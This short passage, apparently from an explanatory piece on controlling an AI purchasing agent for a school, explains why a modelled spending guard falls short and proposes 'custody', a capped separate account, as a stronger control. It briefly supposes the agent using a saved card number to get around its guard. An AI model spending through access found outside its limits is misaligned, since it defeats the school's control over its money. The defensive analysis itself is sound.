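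After the audit, the vendor can still say the modeled guard never lets the ledger exceed 10,000 euros. The claim that the school can never overspend also depends on the payment company, the list of passwords and the tests. The school could make that claim much safer by keeping the monthly budget in a separate account with no overdraft. Ciliberto and colleagues call this protection *custody*, because it controls access to the money itself rather than only the agent's actions. Even if the agent finds a saved card number for that account, or a supplier charges twice, the school can't lose more than the account holds, provided the bank enforces the limit. Orders on credit would remain a risk, so the school would also have to tell its suppliers to refuse them.
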